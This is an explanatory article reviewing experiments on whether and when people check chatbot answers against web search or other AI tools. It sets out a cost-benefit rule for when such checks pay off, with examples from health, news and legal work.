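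People were more likely to open ordinary pages when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, with odds about 1.5 times as high for each standard deviation of perceived difficulty. However, they rated the difficulty after answering, so finding conflicting pages may have led some people to rate a question as harder.

The experiment also lets researchers compare what people said they did with the pages they opened. At the end, Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. 33 people said they always checked, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, and 51 didn't mention checking.

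Yazan and colleagues see these three groups as consistent with the browser records, but the match is loose. Only 54 people opened ordinary pages on some questions and not on others, so at least 61 of the 115 who described conditional checking had opened them on every question or on none. Some may have used AI tools selectively, or checked everything and then believed the chatbot selectively. More than twice as many people opened an ordinary page on every question as said they always checked, so exaggeration alone does not explain the mismatch.

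### Whether the people who checked did better

Participants tended to follow the chatbot. Their odds of choosing the right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Across all the questions, people who visited more AI sources were more accurate, while the number of ordinary pages they visited made no significant difference. The results differ when the questions are divided by whether the chatbot was right. The table, calculated from estimates by Yazan and colleagues, shows how the odds of a right answer changed when each factor rose by one standard deviation. A figure of 1 means no change, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

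| Factor | Chatbot was right | Chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI sources | 1.7* | 1.1 |
| Visits to non-AI pages | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Messages to the chatbot | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trust in chatbots | 1.7* | 0.7* |
| Knowledge of chatbot terms | 0.9 | 1.5* |

AI sources had a significant effect only when the chatbot was right. A second AI tool that agreed with a correct answer may have stopped people from rejecting it. That would usefully reduce underreliance, but most people who check an answer hope to catch an error. The experiment did not establish that AI sources helped people catch errors, but it did not rule this out either, because both estimates were imprecise and the difference between them could be due to chance.

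In another analysis, participants who generally used more AI sources were more accurate than those who used fewer, but a given participant was no more accurate on the questions where they used more AI sources than usual. The advantage may therefore have come from the kind of person who consults several AI tools rather than from the visits themselves. Yazan and colleagues still suggest checking with other AI tools as an alternative to searching, because chatbots can combine many sources quickly, but the evidence for this advice is weaker than the overall result suggests.

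Ordinary pages also might not have helped, because the researchers wrote most of the questions themselves and chose topics on which online sources conflict. A search could easily turn up the chatbot's mistake, and even a participant who checked carefully could end up with an answer the researchers counted as wrong. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. The correct answer was Colombia, but the chatbot answered Venezuela, which Wikipedia's page on the subject ranked above Colombia. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted 2009 as correct, for France, but conceded that 2000, for Estonia, would be right on a slightly different reading of the question.

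The result therefore provides little evidence about questions that one reliable page can settle, such as the title of Kalai's dissertation. Differences like this partly explain why experiments have produced conflicting results on whether checking helps. Whether it helps also depends on how people search. Participants said they looked for agreement between sources, and Yazan and colleagues suspect that many stopped at the first page that matched the chatbot's answer. That page might have repeated a common error.

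Some factors affected people's decisions but not whether they checked. Half the participants had a warm-toned chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants were no less likely to consult other sources, but their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high. People who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did not check more than others, but they did better when the chatbot was wrong.

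### Using both Google and ChatGPT

Most people who use a chatbot also use a search engine, but that isn't evidence that they check one against the other. In Yun and Bickmore's health survey, all but six of the 297 respondents had used a search engine for health information in the past year, so at least 57 of the 63 chatbot users had used both. Only 12 of the chatbot users said they had cross-checked what a chatbot told them, which leaves at least 45 who used both without reporting a check.

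Web traffic data would put all 57 in the same group. Visits to Google and ChatGPT in the same month don't show whether a person asked both about the same thing. People often use them for different purposes, such as asking ChatGPT for an exercise plan and using Google to find a pharmacy. In the same survey, 85% of search engine users had looked up health conditions or symptoms with a search engine, but only 54% of chatbot users had asked a chatbot about them.

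A Google search made right after a chatbot's reply may not be a check on that reply. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to recommend running shoes may accept the recommendation and then search for the cheapest shop that sells them. To classify the search correctly, a researcher would need to know what the person typed and why, as well as which sites they visited and in what order.

Traffic data can also miss checks, because a person can compare two chatbots, ask a doctor or open a textbook without visiting Google. Someone who does use Google to check an answer may compare it with an AI summary instead of an ordinary web page. According to *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026), 77% of US adults come across these summaries in search results at least sometimes. Yazan and colleagues could separate AI summaries from ordinary pages because they recorded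 individual addresses, but a simple count of visits to Google would combine them.

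## Whether checking with search catches errors

Searching can help people catch a chatbot's errors if good pages on the subject exist and are easy to find. But even in the experiment most favourable to search, the improvement was modest, and in five experiments on news, searching made people more likely to believe false stories. A likely reason for the difference is that other websites were already repeating the false news, while the chatbot errors were new ones that researchers had asked a language model to produce.

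### The best case for search

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 American adults nine questions, each with an AI-written answer. Three answers were true, three slightly false and three grossly false. The researchers made the false answers by giving a language model a correct answer and telling it to change either a small but important detail or something substantial, while keeping the answer believable. The questions, such as what happens if you swallow gum, came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

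The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw a screenshot of Google's top three results for each question. The third had to run a prefilled Google search and upload a screenshot of the results. Everyone rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). The table shows the average ratings.

| Answer | No search results | Fixed results | Own search |
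|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Slightly false | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Grossly false | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results made people a little more sceptical of false answers. Ratings of false answers fell by a quarter to two-fifths of a point, and slightly false answers still scored above the middle of the scale. Whether people ran the search themselves made no detectable difference.

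The results look better for search when we compare ratings of true and false answers. Without search results, people rated true answers 0.32 points higher than slightly false ones. Among people who ran their own search, the gap was more than twice as large, at 0.74 points, though they were still far from reliable at telling the two apart.

These averages don't show how many errors people caught. A few participants may have rejected a false answer outright while the rest ignored the search results, or everyone may have become slightly more doubtful. A rating of 3.4 may be fair for an answer that gets one detail wrong and the rest right. The number of people who would have acted on the answer would be more useful, but the experiment didn't measure it.

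Only people who ran their own search gave true answers higher ratings. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount search results when an AI system presents them to support its own answer. The two groups saw results of similar quality, so better results don't explain the difference. However, the difference was small and only just statistically significant.

The experiment may understate what a search can do, because about a third of the screenshots were missing or unusable and some participants may not have searched properly. The researchers also classed about half of the search results in both groups as containing an AI-generated response, so the experiment didn't test ranked links alone.

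### When the false claim is already on the web

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested search on a harder kind of falsehood. Between late 2019 and late 2021, the researchers asked Americans to judge popular news articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

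In the first experiment, the researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group to search online before judging each article. This group rated false or misleading articles as true about 36% of the time, compared with about 30% for people who were not encouraged to search.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched online, and then judged it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had believed a false article changed their answer to false.

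The third experiment repeated the second with new participants at least three months after the articles came out, which gave fact-checkers time to respond. Searching still increased belief in the false articles by about the same amount. The fourth experiment covered only articles about COVID-19. In the fifth, the researchers required a randomly chosen group to search with Google and recorded their search results with a browser extension.

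The table shows how much searching changed the share of people who rated an article as true, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Experiment | False or misleading articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
| 2. Before and after a search | +7.1 | +2.1* |
| 3. Before and after, months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Before and after, COVID-19 only | +6.7 | +3.0* |
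| 5. Separate groups, compulsory search | +10.7 | +15 |

Searching tended to make people believe whatever they looked up. This could still leave someone better off if most of what they look up is true. Suppose a person checks 100 stories and 90 are true. Going by the fifth experiment, searching would lead them to accept 13 or 14 more of the true stories and about one more of the false ones. The same calculation applies to a chatbot that is usually right. But most people check an answer to find out if it's wrong, and in these experiments searching made people less likely to recognize false stories.

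One reason for caution is that the fact-checkers often disagreed, so some of the articles counted as false were debatable. Another is that the before-and-after experiments had no group that judged an article twice without searching. The first and fifth experiments don't have this second problem, and they found the same effect on false articles.

Searching doesn't always increase belief in false claims. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that after 104 people searched online about misleading videos they had watched, their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people already found the videos hard to believe, which may have affected what they searched for and which pages they trusted. Their ratings might also have fallen somewhat without a search.

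### Two studies of health questions

Huang and Hong (2025), in *Exploring User Behavior and Validation Proficiency in Assessing Responses*, asked 15 students to judge ChatGPT's answers to 30 questions about Alzheimer's disease. The students judged the answers first using only their own knowledge, then again with ten Google results beside each one. With the results, they accepted an average of about 22 of the 28 correct answers, up from about 20. They also accepted an average of 1.47 of the two wrong answers, up from 1.

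This resembles the pattern in the news experiments, but it is very weak evidence. Only two of the answers were wrong, and the increase in people accepting them was not quite statistically significant. Everyone first judged the answers without search, so thinking about each question a second time may have changed some judgments.

Huang and Hong also counted "I'm not sure" as rejecting an answer. Their figures imply that students rejected wrong answers 15 times before seeing any search results, but they called the answer incorrect in only three of these cases, so the other 12 must have been "not sure". Much of the apparent harm from searching may therefore have come from unsure students making up their minds, rather than from students who had spotted an error and then accepted the answer.

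*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, made searching optional. It gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Some participants, chosen at random, also saw answers that the researchers had collected in July 2023 from an AI search engine, Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers selected the questions so that exactly half of these answers were wrong.

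People without AI answers said they searched the internet for about 93% of the questions, and about 74% of their answers were right. People who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt used search for only about 19% of the questions, and about 64% of their answers were right.

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows that people may not search even when a search would often have given them the right answer. The researchers didn't randomly assign anyone to search, so they can't say how much the people who didn't search would have gained by doing so. Current chatbots are also much more accurate than the AI answers in the experiment, so it doesn't show that seeing an AI answer makes people less accurate today.

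For some participants, the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to the start of randomly chosen AI answers, regardless of whether the answers were right. These participants used search on about 34% of questions when the answer sounded unsure, compared with 23% when it didn't. They got about 73% of all questions right, nearly as many as people who had no AI.

### Why the experiments disagree

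The experiments differed in whether the errors were already online. Nahar and colleagues had language models invent theirs, so web pages were unlikely to repeat them, and only about 9% of the individual search results contained any wrong answer. The false news stories were already online, and low-quality sites often copy each other's stories. The wrong answers that Yazan and colleagues used were also already online, which may be why visiting ordinary pages didn't clearly help their participants.

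In everyday use, chatbots both invent facts and repeat popular misconceptions. ChatGPT invented a title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, for example, whereas the false claim that Asian elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror appears on several web pages. Searching should therefore catch inventions more often than popular misconceptions. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared the two directly.

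The TruthfulQA questions are about popular misconceptions, such as whether swallowed gum is dangerous, and correct explanations are easy to find because many people have written about them. About 91% of the sets of search results in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues included at least one correct answer. A misconception is harder to catch when few people have noticed or corrected it.

The searches also differed. Nahar and colleagues supplied the query, and participants left it unchanged 97% of the time. In the news experiments, people wrote their own queries, and some chose words that led them back to the false story.

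Studies also differ in whether they require, allow or exclude searching. When people can choose, those who search may differ from those who don't, and they may open more pages when a question is harder. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited many pages were no more accurate than the rest, but searching could still have helped them with questions they would otherwise have got wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants could open the sources that ChatGPT cited, but the researchers asked them not to run their own searches.

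Finally, the tasks differed in difficulty. Participants in the TruthfulQA experiment only had to lower their rating of a false answer, while those who saw the wrong answer about elephants had to choose the right animal from four options. A search could give them good reason to doubt that answer without leading them to the correct one, bottlenose dolphins.

### Where a check can fail

A check can go wrong because of the query itself. In the fifth news experiment, about 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. This was partly because Google returned the original article, but even with that article excluded, the figures were 57% and 18%.

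One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID-19 restrictions. Of the searches that included this phrase, 63% returned at least one unreliable site, compared with none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" before it. Reliable news outlets had little reason to use the phrase, so including it steered people towards sites that shared the article's view.

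People who copied the headline or address tended to have lower digital literacy, so they may also have been worse at judging the results. But the famine example shows that the wording of a query can matter a lot by itself. Someone checking a chatbot's answer would probably do better to search for the original question than to paste in the answer. For example, a search for "Asian elephants first mirror recognition" is likely to return pages about elephants, while "First non-primate animals to recognise themselves in a mirror" could also return pages about dolphins.

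A sensible query can still return poor results. Aslett and colleagues call a subject a "data void" when searches on it return plenty of low-quality sources supporting a claim and few reliable ones. This can happen with a new false story because reliable outlets haven't covered it and fact-checkers need time to respond. Many false stories are never fact-checked.

In the fifth experiment, 38% of people who searched about a false article saw at least one unreliable site in their results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. People who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites were more likely to believe the false article than people who hadn't searched. People who saw only very reliable sites were about as likely to believe it as those who hadn't searched.

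This suggests that poor results cause much of the harm, but good results didn't detectably help people reject false stories. The researchers didn't control who saw which results, so the groups may have differed in other ways, including how they worded their queries.

Even when search results contain the right answer, people can misread them. ChatGPT wrongly told the students in the Alzheimer's study that tremor is common in the disease. The Google results mentioned tremor in connection with Parkinson's disease but didn't clearly say that Alzheimer's is different. To catch the mistake, students had to notice that the information about Parkinson's didn't support ChatGPT's claim about Alzheimer's. Only three of the 15 students rejected ChatGPT's answer after seeing the results.

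Small errors are especially easy to miss, because a page can support most of an answer and contradict one detail. In the TruthfulQA experiment, people who enjoy analytical thinking gave lower ratings than others to grossly false answers, but not to slightly false ones. People who want to think carefully may still miss an error if they don't know which detail to check.

People may also stop checking as soon as something seems to match the answer. One participant in a study by Kim and colleagues reported accepting the AI's answer as correct if the title of a link agreed with it. Yazan and colleagues suspected that their participants took similar shortcuts.

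Stopping early is risky even when the search results are fairly good. In the TruthfulQA experiment, 91% of the sets of results contained the right answer, but only about two-thirds of the individual results did, so someone who read just one had about a one-in-three chance of not seeing it. In the Alzheimer's study, students who clicked on fewer links accepted more of the wrong answers. This is only weak evidence, because the study had 15 students and two wrong answers, and the students who clicked more may simply have been more careful.

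### Confidence after searching

Searching can also make people more confident, whether or not it makes them more accurate. Nahar and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in each rating, again from 1 to 5. For true answers, average confidence was 3.91 without search results, 4.09 with fixed results and 4.32 when people searched for themselves. The extra confidence of those who searched for themselves was mostly justified, since they also rated true answers as more accurate.

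The results for false answers were less clear. For slightly false answers, average confidence was 3.73 among people who had searched and 3.53 among those who saw no results, but the difference could be due to chance. For grossly false answers, people who ran their own search were more confident than those who saw fixed results, but not detectably more confident than those who saw none. Nahar and colleagues conclude that running a search raises confidence for all kinds of answer, a stronger claim than these comparisons support.

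The researchers suggest that people in fields such as healthcare and law might benefit from having to run their own searches. The case for this depends on the purpose, because in their experiment, people's own searches made them more willing to believe true answers than ready-made results did, but were no better at exposing false ones.

More confident people aren't necessarily more accurate. In the medical experiment, people who saw AI answers that expressed no doubt were about as confident in their final answers as people who had no AI, but got fewer right. In the second news experiment, some people were at first unsure whether a false article was true. After searching, more of them decided that it was true than that it was false.

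Checking may also lower people's opinion of the chatbot. Participants in the TruthfulQA experiment rated the AI system on qualities such as competence and reliability. Its average score was 3.55 out of 5 among people who saw no search results and about 3.3 in the other two groups. This is awkward for chatbot makers, because a feature that helps users notice errors could make them like the product less. But the participants were paid to judge other people's questions, and someone who wants a correct answer to their own might appreciate the help.

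## When a check costs more than it is worth

Searching takes time, and it can lead someone to reject a right answer as well as a wrong one. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely each outcome is and how much is at stake. A short calculation combines these factors and shows that some checks do more harm than good, even if they take no time.

### A rule for deciding

The calculation uses five quantities:

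- p, the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong
- d, the chance that a check reveals a wrong answer
- f, the chance that a check overturns a right answer
- L, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- c, the cost of the check, which is mostly the user's time

Someone who acts on an answer without checking it has an average loss of pL. Someone who checks can still go wrong in two ways. The check may miss an error, with probability p(1 − d), or overturn a right answer, with probability (1 − p)f. Assume for now that both mistakes cost L. The average loss is then p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fL, plus the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile if this total is less than pL, which simplifies to:

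L[pd − (1 − p)f] > c

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers are wrong, and that checking exposes 70% of the wrong answers but also leads the user to reject 5% of the right ones. If each check takes three minutes and the user values an hour at $20, a check costs $1. Checking 1,000 answers would then catch 70 errors and introduce 45 new ones, for a net reduction of 25 errors at a cost of $1,000. That is $40 per error avoided, so checking is worthwhile only if a wrong answer would cost the user more than $40.

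Now suppose the chatbot improves and only 5% of its answers are wrong. The same check catches 35 of the 50 errors but overturns about 47 of the 950 right answers, so the user ends up with more wrong answers than before. The check does harm whenever the error rate is below the break-even point, p = f/(d + f), which is 6.7% here. Higher stakes only increase that harm.

The table shows how much must be at stake before a $1 check pays, with d still at 70%.

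| Chance the answer is wrong | Check overturns 5% of right answers | Check never overturns a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 | $7 |
| 10% | $40 | $14 |
| 8% | $100 | $18 |
| 7% | $400 | $20 |
| 5% | Never pays | $29 |
| 2% | Never pays | $71 |

The last column describes a check against a nearly definitive source, such as the title page of Kalai's thesis. Such a check can waste time, but it won't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

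The harm in the middle column comes from following a weak check mechanically. At the break-even point, half of the answers that the check overturns were right. Someone who knows that the chatbot is usually accurate can look for a better source when one page disagrees, instead of dropping the answer immediately. This takes longer but lowers f.

The two kinds of mistake may also differ in cost. A lawyer who leaves out a real precedent usually loses less than one who cites an invented precedent. If rejecting a right answer costs only a fifth as much as accepting a wrong one, the check in the example is worth doing once $16 is at stake, and the break-even point falls to 1.4%.

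The experiments on searching don't give settled values for d and f, which vary with the question and the pages available. Errors that the chatbot and the second source share reduce d. If d fell from 70% to 35% in the original example, the check would do harm however much was at stake.

### Guessing rates and the chance of error

The best-known figures on how often current models get facts wrong are the "hallucination rates" published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Based on a set of factual questions, they measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the correct answer, so they are easy to mistake for p. In October 2026, the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in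 the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

The 59% rate leaves out every question that the model got right, so it isn't the share of the model's answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It guessed wrongly on 11% of the other 42%, or just under 5% of the whole test, and mostly declined to answer the rest. A user can only check answers that the model gives, and about 7% of Carbon's were wrong. The same arithmetic gives about 4% for Argon.

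Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones. If this is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as the Gemini figures suggest, Claude Opus 5.5 got about 65% of the questions right, and about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong. With the illustrative check, an answer from Opus would be worth checking once about $9 was at stake. An answer from Carbon would be worth checking only once nearly $200 was at stake, and an answer from Argon wouldn't be worth checking at all.

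Older results show that the guessing rate can mislead by itself. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported guessing rates of 81% for GPT-5 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. But Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for GPT-5. If we ignore partly correct answers, about 56% of GPT-5's answers and 58% of Haiku's were wrong. A user therefore had no more reason to believe an answer from Haiku, even though it guessed much less often.

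Even the share of wrong answers on this test isn't the p that an ordinary user faces. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. The company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and it doesn't let the models use tools such as web search. Most everyday questions are easier, and a chatbot with search can look up what it doesn't know. But a long reply contains many claims, and one of them may be wrong even if each is very likely to be right.

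For many everyday questions, p may be well below 6.7%, the level below which the check in the example does harm. That is a reason to skip hasty checks on low-stakes answers and to use a good source when an answer matters.

### The time a check takes

The three minutes in the example are hard to replace with a measured figure, because experiments tend to time a whole task rather than the checking alone. The fact-checker Wineburg and McGrew watched took 80 seconds to look into an unfamiliar medical organisation. At $20 an hour, that time costs about 44 cents, which would lower the threshold in the example from $40 to about $18. But he was a professional, and most people would probably take longer to learn as much.

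The time a check takes also depends on whether the answer is right. A real court case may take a minute to find in a database, but an invented one can take much longer because the searcher has to rule out a misspelt name, a wrong year or a gap in the database. If a real case takes one minute and an invented one takes twenty, and 10% are invented, the average check takes about three minutes. But searchers don't know in advance whether a case is real, and those who give up early may leave an invented case unresolved.

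### Whether people respond to the costs

People seem to check more when checking is easier or an error has worse consequences for them, at least in a simple task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* tested the cost-benefit framework in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the suggested path drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

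In the first study, participants who saw only suggestions accepted more wrong ones on medium mazes than on easy ones. Showing them a drawn path made no detectable difference on easy and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on the hardest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50. Solving a maze that large without help takes a lot of effort, so checking a drawn path saves much more work than it does on a small maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the path to help on medium mazes as well.

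The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to check, and overreliance fell more when checking took less effort. In the fourth study, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last study, participants valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

A maze is much easier to check than a chatbot's answer, because a path that crosses a wall is certainly wrong, while a web page that disagrees with a chatbot may itself be mistaken. Participants also practised on ten mazes with the AI (five in the hardest condition) and learned immediately whether each answer was right, which gave them some idea of p. Chatbot users rarely get feedback that quickly.

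Later experiments with chatbots give the framework mixed support. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues searched far less when they already had an AI answer, which makes sense if they were saving effort. The behaviour Yazan and colleagues recorded is harder to explain this way. Their participants earned ten pence for each question they answered, so a one-minute check that was certain to save the ten pence would be worthwhile only for someone who valued their time at less than £6 an hour. Yet 82 of the 199 participants opened an ordinary page on every question. They may have been curious, wanted to do the job properly, or known that the researchers were watching, and a calculation based on money and time leaves out these motives.

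### When checking is a professional duty

Lawyers have to check nearly everything because their errors can have serious consequences. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, predicts in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that any gain in efficiency from AI will bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so its net value to lawyers will often be negligible. The legal news site *Above the Law* quotes a stronger conclusion from the paper, that people have "grossly overestimated" this value, and agrees, at least for law.

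His argument starts from two flaws in the technology: AI models do not understand whether a statement is true, and users can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers, however, have to stand by the accuracy of everything they produce. *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj's shorter version for general readers, cites a study in which AI tools made for law firms hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. It also mentions a UK judge's warning that lawyers who give a court false AI-generated information might face criminal liability. As lawyers trust AI with more, he argues, mistakes harm clients more and checking becomes more important.

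Yuvaraj calls his claim a hypothesis, and one step in it is weaker than the rest. A lawyer who must check everything only has to decide whether to use AI at all, which is worthwhile if it saves more time on the first draft than the checking adds. High stakes make the check more important, but they don't always make it slower. Looking up a citation takes the same time whether a client has $1,000 or $1 million at risk. But high stakes do justify a more thorough check, which for the most important work could take as long as doing the research from scratch.

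Randomised trials have found that AI tools save a lot of time on legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. The students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources. Both improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

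An earlier draft of the paper on the second trial shows more clearly how much time was left for checking. According to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI* (2025), 127 students took part. In five of the six tasks, they finished 14% to 37% faster with Vincent AI and 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview. On a task that took 100 minutes without AI, a student could therefore spend another 12 to 37 minutes checking before using up the time saved.

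The students' times included whatever checking they chose to do, but that checking wasn't enough to satisfy a court. Their finished work still contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. A lawyer would have had to find all of these, and would also have spent time checking passages that turned out to be correct. The students had no client or judge to answer to. The trial therefore suggests that checking doesn't always use up the time saved, but it doesn't show how much time a careful lawyer would save. Both tools date from 2024, and newer ones may need less correction.

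Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on a Canadian legal website, replies that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. On this view, AI moves this checking to a different stage but doesn't create a new duty. A draft that is only 60% right can still save time, because editing it is quicker than starting from a blank page. The critique also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long lawyers take to check AI's work, and that general-purpose chatbots are a poor basis for judging legal AI.

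A practising lawyer disagreed in a comment below the article. He wrote that established research methods lead lawyers to real cases, while a chatbot can send them looking for one that doesn't exist. He added that lawyers have to find out what an AI answer left out.

Both sides have a point, because only the extra checking counts against AI. Searching for an invented case is extra work, but reading a real one is not if the lawyer would have read it anyway. Omissions may take the most work to catch, because checking every citation in a draft won't reveal a precedent that the draft doesn't mention. To find it, the lawyer may have to do the research again. Yuvaraj's hypothesis is therefore most convincing for work that has to be complete, such as a survey of all the relevant precedents, and less convincing for a first draft of a letter. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes the burden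 of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

### Choosing without knowing the odds

The rule needs a value for p, but a user rarely knows it for a particular answer, and a model's average is a poor guide. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian law. They did well on settled contract principles and older cases but struggled with recent changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. The share of errors that the models made with high confidence reached 31.7%. A student who had found a chatbot reliable on old cases would have had little warning that it might be wrong about recent amendments.

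People's own experience is also a poor guide. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of respondents who used chatbots weren't sure whether they had ever come across a hallucination. People who never check have few chances to find out, so they can keep a low estimate of p because they have never tested it. An occasional check on an unimportant answer can therefore be worth more than the rule suggests, because it also helps the user decide when to check in future.

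In a survey of 380 law students, *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* found that those who had encountered fabricated citations reported checking more often. The experience may have made them more careful, but students who check more are also more likely to discover fabrications.

Some people confuse the chance of an error with its consequences. One of Ryser's respondents wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70–80% trust when an answer had to be correct. A chatbot is no more accurate when little depends on its answer. The stakes should instead affect the decision to check, and this person may still make that decision sensibly in practice. About 11% of respondents said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation.

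Checking would be worth much more to a user who knew which answers were doubtful. Suppose that half of a chatbot's answers have a 2% chance of being wrong and half have an 18% chance, with $100 at stake each time. A user who can't tell them apart faces an average chance of 10%, and gains $1.50 per answer after costs by using the illustrative check on every answer. A user who could tell them apart would check only the doubtful half and gain $3.75 per answer, averaged over all answers, which is two and a half times as much.

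When p is unknown, L and c are better guides. Most people know whether an answer is for a pub quiz or a tax return, and they can guess whether one search will find a good source. They may still skip a check they need if they underestimate the stakes, as can happen with a medical question that seems trivial.

### Checks that help other people

The rule counts only the user's own losses, but one person's check can protect others. Suppose 21 members of an online forum see the same chatbot answer, and each would lose $5 by acting on it if it were wrong. The check in the example isn't worth $1 to any one of them, because $5 is well below the $40 threshold. Together they have $105 at stake, so one check would be worth about $2.60 to the group if everyone saw the result. But nobody will check if each member waits for someone else to do it.

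A published correction is what economists call a public good, because everyone can benefit from it whether or not they helped to provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. People making private choices tend to produce too few public goods. A correction in a private chat helps nobody else unless the user passes it on, so the next person to ask the same question may get the same mistake and have to check it again. Users can therefore spend too much time repeating checks and publish too few corrections.

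*Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 accounts in which Reddit users described getting legal advice from AI, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. Some people shared the work of checking by posting the AI's advice for others to evaluate before acting on it, which the paper calls "distributed counsel". A minority compared the answers of several models. Far more often, people didn't mention verification, though some of them may have checked without writing about it.

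Posting advice on a forum for others to check lets more people benefit, but it also shifts the work of checking to people who may not be lawyers. If they confidently reject a correct answer, everyone who reads the thread may be worse off, so a shared check needs to be more reliable than a private one.

Penalties can also give people more reason to check answers that could harm others. An invented precedent wastes the time of the judge and the opposing lawyers, who had no say in whether anyone checked it. When courts punish the lawyer who cited it, that lawyer bears more of the consequences. Ordinary chatbot users face no such penalty for passing on a false answer. Chatbot makers are better placed to check common answers, because fixing an error once can protect everyone who later asks the same question.

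### Making checks cheaper

A chatbot can offer a search button, show its sources or mark passages that may be wrong. Each of these lowers c, but an easier check is an improvement only if it still catches errors.

A search button saves the user little more than the effort of opening a new tab and typing a query. They still have to choose a page, read it and decide what it shows. This may be why some of Yazan's participants opened no outside source despite having one. Showing the results beside the answer saves more effort, and in Nahar's experiment it made people about as sceptical of false answers as running their own search did.

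Asking an AI to help with the check also saves time, but the AI can mislead the checker. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people fact-checked claims either with a chatbot's help or by reading passages from Wikipedia. Those with the chatbot were faster and about as accurate overall, but they became less accurate when its explanation was wrong. In the rule's terms, c fell, but d also fell for the errors the chatbot made.

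In the legal trial, students who used Vincent AI left fewer hallucinations in their work than those who used o1-preview. Vincent AI bases its answers on legal documents and lets users check the answers against them, which may have helped the students catch errors. The tool may also have made fewer errors in the first place, and the trial doesn't separate these two effects.

Marking doubtful passages could help most, because it would tell users where p is high. Vasconcelos and colleagues designed one maze explanation in which the path turned blue after crossing a wall, to make the AI's errors more obvious. But their software had the locations of the walls. A chatbot that could reliably identify its false sentences could correct them instead of marking them. In practice, the marks have to come from an imperfect test, such as a comparison with search results, and readers may assume that unmarked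 sentences are safe. In Kim's experiment, people searched more after expressions of doubt that the researchers had placed at random, which shows that marks can prompt people to check even when they don't indicate likely errors.

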